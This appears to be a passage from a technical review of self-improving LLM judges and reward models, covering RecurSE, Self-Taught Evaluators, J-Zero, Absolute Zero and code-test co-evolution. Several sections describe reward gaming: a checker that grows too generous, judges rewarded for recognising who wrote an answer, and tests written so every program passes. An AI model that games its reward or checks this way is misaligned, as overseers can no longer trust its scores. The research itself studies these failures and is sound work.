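The other two models held up better, and both still scored above their starting level on all four outside tests when training ended. Accuracy on the hard criteria rose from 73.1% to 77.0% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 55.9% to 61.1% for the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. Qwen3.6-27B trained for only 75 steps and, unlike the others, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

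### Choosing when to stop

To choose a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), Liu and colleagues combined the judge's accuracy on the hard criteria, A, with the checker's average error divided by 4, e:

V = [A + 2(1 − e)] / 3.

They call this Pairwise Advantage Validity. The checker's error has a weight of 2 because training depends on the difference between two scores, and both can be wrong. V fell from about 0.74 at step 130 to about 0.70 at step 200 because the checker had lost more than the judge had gained.

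Choosing by the judge's accuracy alone would have led to step 180, where scores on only two of the four outside tests were better than before training. Any weight between about 1.6 and 11 selects step 130. The margin of error for step 130 is wide enough to include a V of 0.70, but repeating the selection with a different third of the prompts left out each time always led to step 130 or 140.

Both parts of V require the human-verified labels. A loop that decided by its own scores would have kept going, because you can't tell from the reward that the checker has become too generous. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) reports a similar problem in programs that learn to drive. When a loop used its own critic to decide whether to keep each new version, it kept one new version in every run, and each did worse in an unfamiliar city than the version it replaced. A judge that the loop could not influence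 rejected all 15 new versions.

### Comparisons with other sources of feedback

Liu and colleagues also trained the 9-billion-parameter judge in five other ways. Where two figures appear, they are for the selected checkpoint and the end of training:

| Source of feedback | Hard criteria (%) | RubricBench (%) | HealthBench (%) | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated copy (RecurSE) | 73.7 / 75.9 | 79.1 / 77.8 | 85.9 / 82.9 | 0.441 / 0.345 |
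| Frozen copy | 62.7 / 61.3 | 76.5 / 77.8 | 85.0 / 76.0 | 0.442 / 0.454 |
| Outside 27B checker | 73.1 / 72.4 | 79.9 / 79.4 | 79.8 / 79.7 | 0.471 / 0.459 |
| Majority vote | 65.3 / 56.5 | 73.1 / 73.0 | 82.5 / 83.5 | 0.447 / 0.435 |
| 6,400 teacher examples | 64.2 | 76.2 | 81.0 | 0.329 |
| 17,000 teacher examples | 70.2 | 77.1 | 83.5 | 0.394 |

The most informative comparison is with a frozen copy of the judge's starting weights. If training only transferred the model's existing checking ability to the judge, the frozen copy should have worked nearly as well as the updated one. The frozen copy raised accuracy on the hard criteria by only 1.9 points and the updated copy by 12.9, so most of the larger gain depended on the copy changing during training. Liu and colleagues argue that judging a response and checking a judgment are the same skill, so progress at one helps the other. The result fits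 that explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that the copy mainly learned to use the scoring scale properly.

With majority voting, scores rose early and then collapsed to below the starting level, much as they had in mathematics. The best gain, 4.5 points, is a rough estimate of how much sharpening alone might achieve here. Neither majority voting nor the frozen copy comes close to RecurSE on the hard criteria, so sharpening is unlikely to explain the whole result.

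The larger outside checker did almost as well as RecurSE on the hard criteria and better on RubricBench and summaries, but it left the judge worse on HealthBench than before training. Liu and colleagues conclude that a larger checker can't replace one that changes along with the judge, but these results are too mixed to support that.

The judge learned to imitate the teacher examples, which were judgments by four other models. Liu and colleagues think these examples helped less because a fixed collection soon becomes too easy, whereas the judge's own new judgments keep including borderline cases. But this comparison also changes the training method from reinforcement learning to imitation. None of the five comparisons used correct labels as the reward, which would have shown how much room for improvement there was. None used coin flips as the reward either, although these had produced large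 gains in an older Qwen model.

The better judge was also useful for training other models. Liu and colleagues used it to label preference pairs and trained the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, rose from 80.9% to 81.5%. Training on the untrained judge's labels instead lowered the score to 79.0%.

### What the loop received from outside

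RecurSE is a closed loop in the sense that the model computes every reward. The proof that new weights can't hold more information about the truth than the old ones assumes that everything entering the loop comes from the old weights. That proof doesn't apply to RecurSE, because the model did not write the material it judged.

The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of about 110,000 prompts and rubrics. Frontier models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview drafted the criteria, using a sample response and principles set by the researchers (Li, Zhao and colleagues, *RubricHub*, 2026). A model then merged the drafts and added stricter criteria based on what distinguished the best responses. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about how the code handles a particular difficult case.

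Good rubrics do a large part of a judge's work in advance by turning vague questions into ones that a model can settle by careful reading. For example, a model can check whether every sentence begins with "highway" from the response alone, but may need facts it lacks to judge whether the response is good. A closed loop has the best chance of helping with questions that careful reading can settle. The judge had rubrics both before and after training, so rubrics alone don't explain the rise in accuracy, but they may explain why the loop had something to improve.

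The responses came from a pool of 16 models. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues took one response from a weak model, two from middling models and one from a strong model, so that the judge would see many borderline cases. The judge read 6,400 responses over 200 steps, 32 at each step. A model that practised only on its own answers would have seen a narrower range of mistakes, and probably more that it couldn't recognise.

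### How much a choice of checkpoint can convey

The human-verified labels had one route into the final judge, which was the choice of checkpoint. Liu and colleagues saved the weights every ten steps, so there were 20 to choose from. If L stands for the labels and C for the chosen checkpoint, then

I(L;C) ≤ H(C) ≤ log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits.

The 250 or so labels could hold up to 250 bits, but at most 4.3 bits could affect the judge through the choice of checkpoint. The true figure is probably lower, because the checkpoint at step 10 is unlikely to be the best and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same.

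On the hard criteria alone, the judge at step 130 gave about 32 more correct verdicts than the untrained one. A message of 4.3 bits is just long enough to identify one of the 20 judges that training had already produced. It is too short to specify which 32 verdicts to change, so the corrections must have come from the training.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also inflates the result. If all 20 checkpoints were equally accurate and their errors were independent, the highest score on 250 criteria would be about five points too high on average. Checkpoints from one run tend to make the same mistakes, so the real effect should be smaller. Either way, it is much smaller than 12.9 points, and it doesn't affect the outside tests, which weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

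For the 9-billion-parameter model, the 4.3 bits still made the difference between a gain of 3.2 points and a loss of 2.4 on the complete rubrics. Bits matter more when they affect every judgment, like the sign of the piece-advantage term in Samuel's checkers program. The choice of checkpoint affects every verdict the judge gives, while a label for a single question carries at most one bit and corrects one verdict.

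Choices among prompts can be just as valuable. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) tested how well models recalled facts with up to 16 different prompts for each type of fact. Picking the prompt with a large set of labelled examples gave accuracy 5 to 7 points higher than picking it with only five. Picking one of 16 prompts conveys at most 4 bits. Yuan and colleagues found an even larger effect from a one-bit choice between two sets of scoring instructions for the same untrained judge. The judge's agreement with people was 26.6% when the instructions described a multiple-choice scale and 65.1% when they awarded points for separate qualities.

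Small changes to the weights can also have large effects. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. That is too little space to contain methods for solving word problems, so the methods must have been in the model already. Some of the gain may have come from presenting answers properly, since the same model scored 88.2% without this training in a different setup. The training also used tens of thousands of rewards based on correct answers. The experiment shows that a small update can bring out an existing ability, but it doesn't show that a model could find the update without outside help.

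### Information in the design

The limit of 4.3 bits covers only the choice of checkpoint. Researchers who compare several versions of a method on labelled data and keep the best one also pass information from the labels to the model. Choosing among k versions conveys up to log₂ k bits, so ten two-way choices could convey up to ten bits.

Liu and colleagues chose the checker's output format, the descriptions of the five scores, the mix of weak and strong responses, and whether to update the checker. Some of these choices follow from general reasoning and may not have depended on the labels at all. But the experiment that showed the advantage of the 0–4 format used verified verdicts. Without them, the YES/NO version would have looked slightly better because its reward rose more.

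Wu and colleagues made similar choices. In each of the four rounds they picked one of ten checkpoints, which could add up to 13 bits of information in total, and they also adjusted how strongly to favour short answers. If outside evaluations guided these choices, the choices also brought outside information into a loop whose rewards all came from the model.

The Gemma runs help separate the effect of the stopping point from the effect of the design. Gemma scored higher on all four outside tests at step 200 than before training, so it would have improved even without using labels to choose a checkpoint. It gained 2.8 points on HealthBench but only 0.1 on ProfBench. The rubrics and responses still came from other models, and Gemma used the same training recipe as Qwen, including the separate output format.

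## Judges trained on pairs whose better answer is known in advance

RecurSE's checker became too generous, and its grades came from the same weights as the judgments it graded. Developers can avoid this by producing two answers in a way that determines which is better before any model judges them. For example, a teacher who copies a correct proof and adds an error to one line of the copy knows which version is wrong without marking either. These labels depend on how each answer was produced, so a judge's mistakes don't directly affect them. But the designers have to assume that one method produces the better answer, and the labels are only as good as that assumption.

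### Good answers to the wrong question

In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), Wang, Kulikov and colleagues took 20,582 requests people had sent to ChatGPT and had another model, Mixtral, answer each one. Mixtral then wrote a good answer to an altered version of the request. If the original asks how long two pumps take to fill a tank, the altered one might ask how long they take to empty it. They labelled this second answer "worse" because it was written for a different request. Most of the pairs that Whitehouse and colleagues later used for *J1* got their worse answer the same way.

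The judge was a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. It wrote 15 judgments of each pair, except in the first round, when Mixtral wrote them. The researchers kept one judgment whose verdict matched the label, or dropped the pair if none did. This filter can let bad reasoning through, since 15 random guesses would almost always include a match. After each round, the researchers fine-tuned the original Llama model on the kept judgments and used the resulting model as the judge in the next round.

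Wang and colleagues ran five rounds. For comparison, they also ran four rounds with the same kind of training on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 pairs of responses with human ratings:

| RewardBench section | Before training | Constructed labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.6% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Chat Hard | 58.9% | 84.2% | 77.2% |
| Safety | 69.2% | 91.5% | 91.6% |
| Reasoning | 78.5% | 81.0% | 85.1% |
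| Average | 76.1% | 88.3% | 87.0% |

(Wang and colleagues give the starting average as 75.4%, which includes a fifth section that the later averages leave out.) In 2024 this result matched the best judges trained on human labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) then reported 96.4% in *Skywork-Reward-V2* for a model with only 8 billion parameters. They also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably improve scores on newer tests.

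About half of the gain from constructed labels came from Chat Hard, where the test pairs resembled the training pairs. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) took 226 of its 456 Chat Hard pairs from two collections in which the worse response answers a similar but different prompt. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built those collections for *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, to identify judges that favour polish over relevance. In one collection, the better response is a weak model's answer to the real request, and the worse response is a more polished answer to a similar request. The worse responses in Wang and colleagues' training pairs also answer a similar but different prompt.

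Most of the remaining gain came from the safety section, which has no such resemblance. Training on human labels from HelpSteer2 raised the safety score just as much, although those labels rate qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, not safety, so training on either set probably brought out a standard the model already had. Results were mixed on two other tests that use human preferences. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%, though GPT-4 scored just 79.1%, and accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

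A simpler way to get a worse answer is to ask a model for one. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, training on these pairs raised the judge's RewardBench average to 80.7%, compared with 83.8% when the worse answers were written for altered requests. Zeng and colleagues had earlier found a likely reason. When they asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were unhelpful, most of its answers were either correct or obviously wrong, and neither kind makes a useful training pair.

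### Planted errors in descriptions of images

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to judges that look at images. A Llama model with 11 billion parameters wrote the answers, spoiled some of them and judged the pairs. For captions and other long answers, the model changed one or two details while keeping the length and style. For questions with short answers, it answered 16 times, and the most common answer was labeled the better one if it appeared at least five times. Because these short-answer labels come from a vote, they can repeat the model's usual mistakes.

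Lin and colleagues kept a judgment for training only if the verdict was right with the answers in both orders. Over four rounds, accuracy on VL-RewardBench rose from 38.3% to 53.8%, with a dip in the third round. The score for spotting invented details rose from 30.4% to 51.4%. On a second benchmark, the safety score rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%, and Lin and colleagues note that they had created no harmful responses to train on. Some of the starting scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing between two responses, so part of the gain may come from correcting a consistent bias or giving more readable verdicts.

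Majority answers made better labels than the answer key, by 8.6% and 9.5% on the two most relevant sets of questions. One reason is that the judge agreed with the majority answers more often, so more pairs passed the filter. When the researchers made the training sets equally large, the gap narrowed but didn't close. They suspect the judge often matched the answer key for bad reasons. In one example, a response added an extra digit when copying a long number from an image. The judge chose the other response, which was right, but only because that response described the font and layout. This problem should affect majority labels too, so the result remains partly unexplained.

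### A task-setter, a solver and a judge

In both of these methods, the fault in the worse answer is deliberate and stays much the same from round to round. *J-Zero*, which researchers at KAIST and Google DeepMind published in August 2026, instead takes its pairs from two models that change throughout training. One model, the *task-setter*, writes requests, and the other, the solver, answers them. Both start as copies of the same Qwen model, with 4 billion parameters in the main experiments. The judge is a separate reward model that reads a request and an answer and outputs a number.

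Each round has three stages. The task-setter first trains for 5 steps to write requests that the solver answers badly. If the solver's answers to a request get an average score of r̄ from the judge, on a scale from 0 to 1, the task-setter's reward is

max(0, 1 − r̄ − penalty),

where the penalty grows with the number of similar requests in the batch. The solver then trains for 15 steps to get high scores from the judge, on the requests where the scores of its answers vary most. Finally, the judge trains for 8 steps on two kinds of preference pair.

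In the first kind of pair, the solver and the task-setter answer the same request. The solver's answer is labeled "better" because the solver has been training to answer requests, while the task-setter has only been training to write them.

For the second kind, the task-setter splits a request into three to five smaller tasks, the solver does each one, and the task-setter combines the results. The combined answer is labeled as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt. For a request to plan a week in Paris for a family with two children, the smaller tasks were to find transport, choose hotels, plan activities, suggest restaurants and lay out the schedule.

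Splitting a task helps only if the solver can do the parts reliably. Suppose a request has four parts and all of them must be right. A solver that gets each part right 90% of the time, independently, will get all four right 66% of the time. If it gets each part right only 60% of the time, it will get all four right 13% of the time, and a single attempt at the whole request may well do better.

The judge learns from both kinds of pair by reducing the loss

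L = −log σ(J(x,y⁺) − J(x,y⁻)),

where J is the judge's score, x is the request, y⁺ and y⁻ are the answers labelled better and worse, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). If the judge already scores the "better" answer two points higher, the loss is 0.13 and the pair has little effect. If the judge scores it two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the pair pushes the scores about seven times as hard. Pairs on which the judge and the label disagree therefore matter most, whichever of them is wrong.

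### How often the labels were right

The researchers checked the labels by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. They showed it the answers in both orders and left out ties. The table converts Claude's agreement with the labels into information with the formula 1 − h(p), assuming that errors are symmetric and that its verdicts are the ground truth.

| Label | Stage | Agreement | Bits per pair |
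|---|---|---|---|
| Solver over task-setter | First round | 87.9% | 0.47 |
| Solver over task-setter | Late rounds | about 66% | under 0.08 |
| Split task over single attempt | First round | 21.1% | 0.26, if reversed |
| Split task over single attempt | Late rounds | 70–80% | 0.12–0.28 |

The solver's advantage shrank as the task-setter wrote harder requests, which neither model could answer well. A drop of about 22 points in agreement removed more than four-fifths of the information. The labels for split tasks were mostly wrong for the first three rounds and mostly right from the fourth. In the first round they were informative only to someone who knew to reverse them, but the judge trained on them without reversing them.

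According to *J-Zero*, the judge always had a usable signal because one kind of label was reliable when the other wasn't. But the training data contained equal numbers of both, so the average label in the first round was right 54.5% of the time. A learner that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would have learned less than 0.01 bits from each label. The judge can see the answers, so it may have been able to treat the two kinds differently. Waiting until the fourth round to add the split tasks would have been safer, but knowing when to add them takes a check like Claude's.

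Claude's verdicts are also sometimes wrong. If Claude were wrong on 10% of the pairs, independently of whether the labels were right, labels that agreed with it 66% of the time would be right 70% of the time. Agreement could also overstate the labels' accuracy if Claude's verdicts favored the same superficial features that the solver had learned to produce.

A larger uncertainty is how much new information the labels gave this judge. Suppose that it ranked 90% of the late pairs correctly before training, and that its errors were unrelated to those of the labels, which were right 66% of the time. When the two disagreed, the judge would be right 82% of the time, yet those pairs would produce the largest updates in training. The researchers didn't report the starting judge's accuracy on the same pairs, so we can't tell how close this example is to what happened.

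### What updating the judge did for the solver

The main comparisons measure the solver's answers after up to ten rounds. "Checkable tasks" are mostly mathematics, reasoning and precise instructions. "Open-ended tasks" include creative writing and general requests, and other models graded the answers to them.

| Training | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 | 27.2 |
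| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | 34.5 |
| Judge updated on solver/task-setter pairs only | 53.2 | 18.7 | 36.0 |
| Judge updated on split-task pairs only | 53.7 | 19.6 | 36.6 |
| Judge updated on both | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |

About 7 of the 10 points gained came from using a frozen judge, which learned nothing during the loop. Updating the judge added the other 3 points and helped most on open-ended tasks. R-Zero, an earlier system that uses majority votes instead of a judge, reached only 49.6 on checkable tasks and 12.7 on open-ended ones, and it got worse after two rounds.

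The solver with the frozen judge did about as well as the one with the updated judge for three rounds, then stopped improving. The researchers attribute this to the solver reaching the limit of what the frozen judge could distinguish. But the split-task labels also became mostly right in the fourth round, so the updated judge may have done better because its training data improved.

A test with a smaller judge also counts against the idea that a frozen judge's accuracy simply limits the solver. This judge has 3 billion parameters instead of 8 billion, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues had measured its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, at 81.1%, compared with 92.8% for the larger one. Yet the solver averaged 35.8 with the smaller frozen judge and 34.5 with the larger one. When the judge was updated, the solver averaged about 37.5 with either. How well a judge trains a solver evidently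 depends on more than its accuracy on a benchmark.

It is also odd that split-task pairs worked so well on their own. If their labels were as unreliable in that run as in the full one, the judge trained for three rounds on mostly wrong preferences and still ended up more useful than a frozen judge. Later rounds may have repaired the damage, or some of the benefit may not depend on correct labels. Training the judge on random labels would help distinguish these explanations.

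### What the judge itself learned

The researchers also tested the judge on RM-Bench after every round. *RM-Bench* (2024) introduced this benchmark to test whether reward models prefer substance or style, and reported that even leading models struggled to beat random guessing when style favored the wrong response. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that each prompt comes with a right and a wrong response, each in three versions: plain, longer, and longer with added formatting. In Easy pairs the right response has the more elaborate style, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Hard pairs the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

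| RM-Bench pairs | Before training | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97.4% | 96.7% |
| Normal | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Hard | 85.1% | 89.9% |
| Average | 92.6% | 94.0% |

A small model of the judge reproduces this pattern. Suppose that the difference between its scores for two responses is

q + c·s,

where q is the difference in quality as the judge sees it, s is the difference in style, and c is how much style counts. Reducing c corrects some Hard pairs, spoils a few Easy pairs that the judge had got right thanks to style, and leaves Normal pairs alone because s is zero. The judge's improvement looks almost entirely like a smaller c. When both responses had the same style, it was no better at telling right from wrong than before.

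A solver trained against a judge that favors elaborate answers will learn to write them, so a smaller c could make the judge more useful even without any new understanding. It may also explain why the gain was largest for chat (3.7 points) and close to zero for code and safety. However, another version of the same judge, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained with additional pairs whose original labels they had reversed, scored higher, with 93.5% on Hard pairs and 96.0% on average.

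### Where the signal came from

The designers of *J-Zero* contributed the belief that the solver's answers are better than the task-setter's, and that splitting a task beats a single attempt. Each belief is a choice between two directions, so together they carry at most two bits. If W stands for everything in the starting weights of all the models, T for the truth and W′ for the final judge, then

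I(T;W′) ≤ I(T;W) + 2,

counting no other design choices. Yet the judge trained on about 512 pairs per round, and at 0.47 bits each, the 256 solver/task-setter pairs in the first round seem to supply 120 bits.

Both figures are right because they describe different observers. The labels would provide 120 bits to an observer who couldn't evaluate the answers at all. An observer with the starting weights and unlimited computation could reproduce every answer and, given the designers' two bits, every label. The labels help a real judge because it can't reproduce them this way.

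Part of the remaining new information came from extra computation. Splitting a task requires five to seven pieces of writing instead of one, and training the judge to prefer the combined answer stores some of what that computation produced in the judge's weights. Search can improve a position evaluator in a game in the same way, but the rules of the game determine who has won. Nothing in this loop checks that the combined answer is better than the single attempt, and for three rounds it usually was not.

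The judge may also have gained knowledge from the solver. The judge is built on Llama and learned from the answers of a Qwen model, which could contain facts or methods the judge lacked. The system is therefore less self-contained than it appears.

The largest outside contribution came before the first round. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had trained the starting judge on 26 million preference pairs selected with the help of human annotators. The annotators could use search engines and have code run, so some of their labels rested on evidence from the world. In a test of one stage of the selection, human selection of pairs raised the average score by 2.3 points, while selection by language models alone raised it by 0.1. The ten rounds of the loop added about 5,000 pairs, or 0.02% of the original number, so "zero data" fairly describes the loop but not the judge. Wang and colleagues acknowledge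 that their method similarly depends on a starting model that already matches human preferences reasonably well.

The starting judge also influenced the labels indirectly. It doesn't choose which answer in a pair is labeled better, but the solver has been trained to write answers that it rates highly. If the judge overrates confident answers, the solver will write more of them than the task-setter does, and training on the labels will then reinforce the judge's bias. Split-task pairs could counteract this because they label the solver's usual answer as the worse one.

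### Learning who wrote the answer

A judge can also match constructed labels by recognising how each answer was produced. In the late solver/task-setter pairs, the label was right about 66% of the time. A perfect judge of quality would disagree with the wrong labels and incur a loss on them, while a judge that could always recognise the solver's writing would match every label. Training on the loss alone therefore favours the second judge, even if it could not assess quality at all.

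The two answers in a split-task pair are written under different instructions, which leaves obvious clues to which is which. When the solver answers in one attempt, it is told to reason step by step and box its final answer. The instructions for combining the parts call for only the final answer, without unnecessary length, and for a box only if the answer is a definite value such as a number. For a travel plan or an email, a judge could often identify the single attempt by its visible reasoning or stray box. It could then learn to mark down those features wherever they appear. Solver/task-setter pairs carry less of this risk because both models receive the same instructions.

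Learning such clues might explain the gain on RM-Bench. If the combined answers were plainer than the single attempts, training the judge to prefer them would make it favour elaborate style less, whether or not the combined answers were better. This is only a possibility, because the researchers didn't compare the lengths or formatting of the two kinds of answer. But the judge can't have learned only to recognise authorship, because it would then have lost accuracy on the unrelated pairs in RM-Bench.

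The clues differ between methods. Lin and colleagues kept the length and style of the captions the same when they spoiled them, which leaves fewer clues. In Wang and colleagues' pairs, the clue is that the worse answer doesn't address the request. This is a real fault, so learning to look for it is useful, but it won't help a judge when both answers address the request and one contains a subtle mistake.

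Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that solvers, task generators and judges trained together may adapt to one another while their performance by independent standards stalls or falls. The solver's benchmark scores rose through all ten rounds, which is evidence against this happening over that period, but they don't measure what the judge had learned to look for.

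To test whether the judge is learning to recognise quality or the author, the researchers could keep some of the pairs that Claude marked as mislabelled out of training. The solver wrote the worse answer in those pairs. If the judge chose the solver's answer more often after training than before, it would be learning to recognise the author, and if it chose the task-setter's answer more often, it would be learning to recognise quality.

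## Feedback from running code and checking proofs

The labels in *J-Zero* were only as good as its designers' guess about which answer would be better. Code and formal mathematics can supply labels without such a guess. An interpreter runs a program and returns its actual output, whatever a model predicted. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows the rules.

### Whether a program's output is new information

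Consider a short program that takes a list of numbers, finds the sum of every unbroken run within the list, adds up those sums, and then adds the digits of the total. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 the total is 50, so the output is 5. Nobody has to observe the world to find this out. If P is the program, i its input and O its output, then

H(O|P,i) = 0,

as long as the program uses no randomness and reads nothing except its input. An observer with unlimited computation would therefore learn nothing from the interpreter.

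A language model is a bounded observer and often mispredicts what a program will output. If it gave the right output a probability of one in eight, seeing that output gives it three bits of information. As with the labels in *J-Zero*, how much there is to learn depends on the observer. The result is also an outside signal, like the ruling on who won a game of Go, because it comes from beyond the model's weights and its own outputs.

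The output of some programs depends on data the model hasn't seen. If a program trains a classifier on hospital records and prints its accuracy, even a reasoner with unlimited computation could not work out that number from the code alone. Running the program gives the model facts about the world as well as the results of computation.

### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on programming tasks that the model set for itself, with a Python interpreter supplying the answers. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, one of which the model has to work out. In *deduction* it predicts the output, and in *abduction* it looks for an input that produces a given output. In *induction* it writes the program from a short description and some examples of inputs and outputs.

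A deduction task goes through four steps:

1. The model reads a few earlier tasks and writes a new program and an input for it.
2. Python runs the program. The system discards the task if the program crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The model tries several times to predict the output by reasoning, without running anything.
4. The system compares the predictions with the real output and rewards the model for both solving and setting the task.

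A correct prediction gets a reward of 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. The reward for setting the task is 1 − r̄, where r̄ is the share of attempts that succeeded, or 0 if all or none of them succeeded. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task solved once and 0.125 for a task solved seven times, so the model does best by setting tasks it can only just solve.

The loop started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model's average score on three coding tests from 56.6% to 61.6%. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it had practised no mathematics problems. Two other models trained from the same Qwen model on 22,000 curated coding problems gained only 3.6 and 4.6 points in mathematics.

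Much of the gain in mathematics could still come from drawing out ability the model already had. A related Qwen model had gained 21 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, and when Zhao and colleagues applied their method to a Llama model, it gained only 3.4 points in mathematics. Training a copy of the model on the same tasks with random rewards would show how much the interpreter's answers mattered.

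Training the model to set good tasks mattered less than training it to solve them. The full method raised the overall average of an ordinary Qwen model by 7.0 points. Training the model only to solve tasks raised it by 5.6 points, and training on deduction alone raised it by 3.5.

### Trivial tasks and the case for outside material

A model learns nothing from an interpreter's output if it could already predict that output. According to Liu and colleagues, who applied the data processing inequality to self-play, the model in Absolute Zero tends to drift toward trivial programs such as f(x) = x. The reward is meant to discourage this, since the model earns nothing for setting a task that it always solves. But every valid task goes into the store that later rounds draw on, even if it earned no reward.

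Liu and colleagues ran the loop for nine rounds with a 3-billion-parameter model and estimated the epiplexity of the tasks (how much structure a bounded learner could extract from them) after each round. On abduction tasks, the average reward for solving rose from 0.15 to 0.94, while the reward for setting tasks fell from −0.15 to −0.46. This could mean that the solver improved, the tasks became simpler, or both. Epiplexity, by contrast, moved between about 49,000 and 183,000 bits and ended almost where it had started.

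Liu and colleagues take these swings as a sign that the loop wasn't producing a steady supply of things to learn. However, the estimates mostly jump between two levels. Their method takes the estimate from whichever pass through the data gives the shortest overall description, so choosing a different pass could produce such a jump even if the tasks had hardly changed.

They propose three principles for loops that keep improving. The first is to use the solver's progress to improve how tasks are set and checked, so that both keep up with the solver. The second is to give the model more parameters or more time to reason as the tasks get richer. The third is to have the system look for outside material, guided by the solver's failures, and build new tasks around it. They argue that a fixed collection of documents isn't enough, because the loop would train on the same material repeatedly.

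Their experiments identify the problem but don't test these solutions. The argument for outside material is strongest for questions about the world, because the model's weights may not contain the answers. For programs, the interpreter can already supply any answer, so outside material would mainly help the model think of different questions.

### Training a judge on what programs did

A judge that can't run a program has to work out what it would print to tell whether it passes a test. The judge can learn this if, during training, it predicts the output, the program is run, and the judge is trained on the error. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trains a model this way on programs that strong models wrote for programming competitions. A prediction earns +1 if it matches the real output and −1 if it doesn't. The aim is for the model to simulate its own solutions. But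 judging a solution also requires knowing what the program should print, which running it doesn't reveal.

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, trained ForeCritic, a judge with 9 billion parameters, to compare two machine-learning programs written for the same task and give its verdict directly. It learned from 5,000 pairs, each labelled with the program that had scored higher on test data. On 12,438 other pairs, its accuracy rose from 54.5% to 79.4%, which raised the information in each verdict from less than 0.01 bits to about 0.27 bits. Even a judge with unlimited reasoning ability would have gained information from the labels, because the scores depended on data that the judge did not see in full.

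Some of what ForeCritic learned was specific to its training set. All 26 tasks appeared in training, and many of the test pairs included a program from the training pairs. On the 501 test pairs where both programs were new, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 71.5%. That gain is almost as large as the overall one, so the judge did not depend on having seen the programs, though it may have depended on knowing the tasks.

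Lee and colleagues also prove a relative of the data processing inequality. Let X be everything the judge can read, and let η_k(X) be the probability that program k would win, given X. However the judge imagines the programs running before it decides,

accuracy ≤ E[max_k η_k(X)].

The right-hand side is the accuracy of a judge that always picks the likelier winner. An imagined run comes from X, so it can't contain evidence that X lacks. Lee and colleagues connect this to their finding that a general-purpose Qwen judge was right 52.8% of the time without reasoning and 53.1% with it. But the theorem only gives an upper limit on accuracy, and ForeCritic's results on new programs suggest that this limit is well above 53%, so reasoning had plenty of room to help this judge. Reasoning probably failed to help because the model didn't know which methods work well on such data.

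When a program runs quickly, a judge can look at the result. *BigCodeArena* (2025) reports that code judges were generally more accurate when given execution results such as logs and screenshots. Training a judge on past runs is more useful when a run takes hours. Three AI agents that write machine-learning programs finished 4.4 to 7.5 times faster when ForeCritic, a judge trained this way, chose between candidates, and their average scores stayed about the same or rose. All three scored lower with another fast judge that was right only 56% of the time.

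None of this shows that a judge trained on running code gets better at judging essays or research proposals. Lee and colleagues tested ForeCritic only on programs, and Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics were in solving problems rather than judging solutions. The habit of tracing a program step by step might help a judge check an argument, but knowing which machine-learning methods suit which data probably wouldn't.

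### Learning to write tests

A judge can also express its verdict as a test for a computer to run. For a program that should find the largest number in a list, one test might be that the list 3, 9, 4 must give 9. Suppose the program starts from zero and switches to any larger number it finds. It passes this test but returns 0 for the list −5, −2, when the answer should be −2. A judge that relies on incomplete tests like this one has a high false-positive rate, even if the interpreter runs them all correctly.

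Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to write both programs and tests. They first worked out when a model can use its own tests to pick the best program. Let p_u be the share of its tests that are correct. Suppose a wrong program passes a correct test with probability p₀₁ and an incorrect test with probability p₀₀, while a right program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. On average, a right program then beats a wrong one by

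μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀

per test. If μ is positive, enough tests will almost always put the right program ahead.

Suppose that 60% of the tests are correct and that a wrong program passes half of those. If it passes 10% of the incorrect tests, μ is 0.26. If it passes 80% of them, μ is −0.02, and writing more tests makes the wrong program more likely to win. This could happen when a model misreads the problem in the same way while writing the program and the tests.

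Wang and colleagues guarded against this by using problems that came with trusted tests, which identified the correct programs. If every correct program passed a new test, the reward was the number of wrong programs the test caught. If any correct program failed it, the penalty was the number of wrong programs that passed. The model's programs became 5.3% more accurate on average. When the model wrote 16 programs and 16 tests for each problem and submitted the program that passed the most tests, the gain was 9.0%.

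*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no trusted tests. The system runs the model's programs against tests the model also wrote, and looks for a group of programs and tests that agree. It rewards the programs in that group, and it rewards a test if a program chosen from the group passes it. A model could exploit this by writing tests that every program passes. To discourage that, the system automatically makes small changes to copies of the chosen program and rewards a test more when more of the altered copies fail it.

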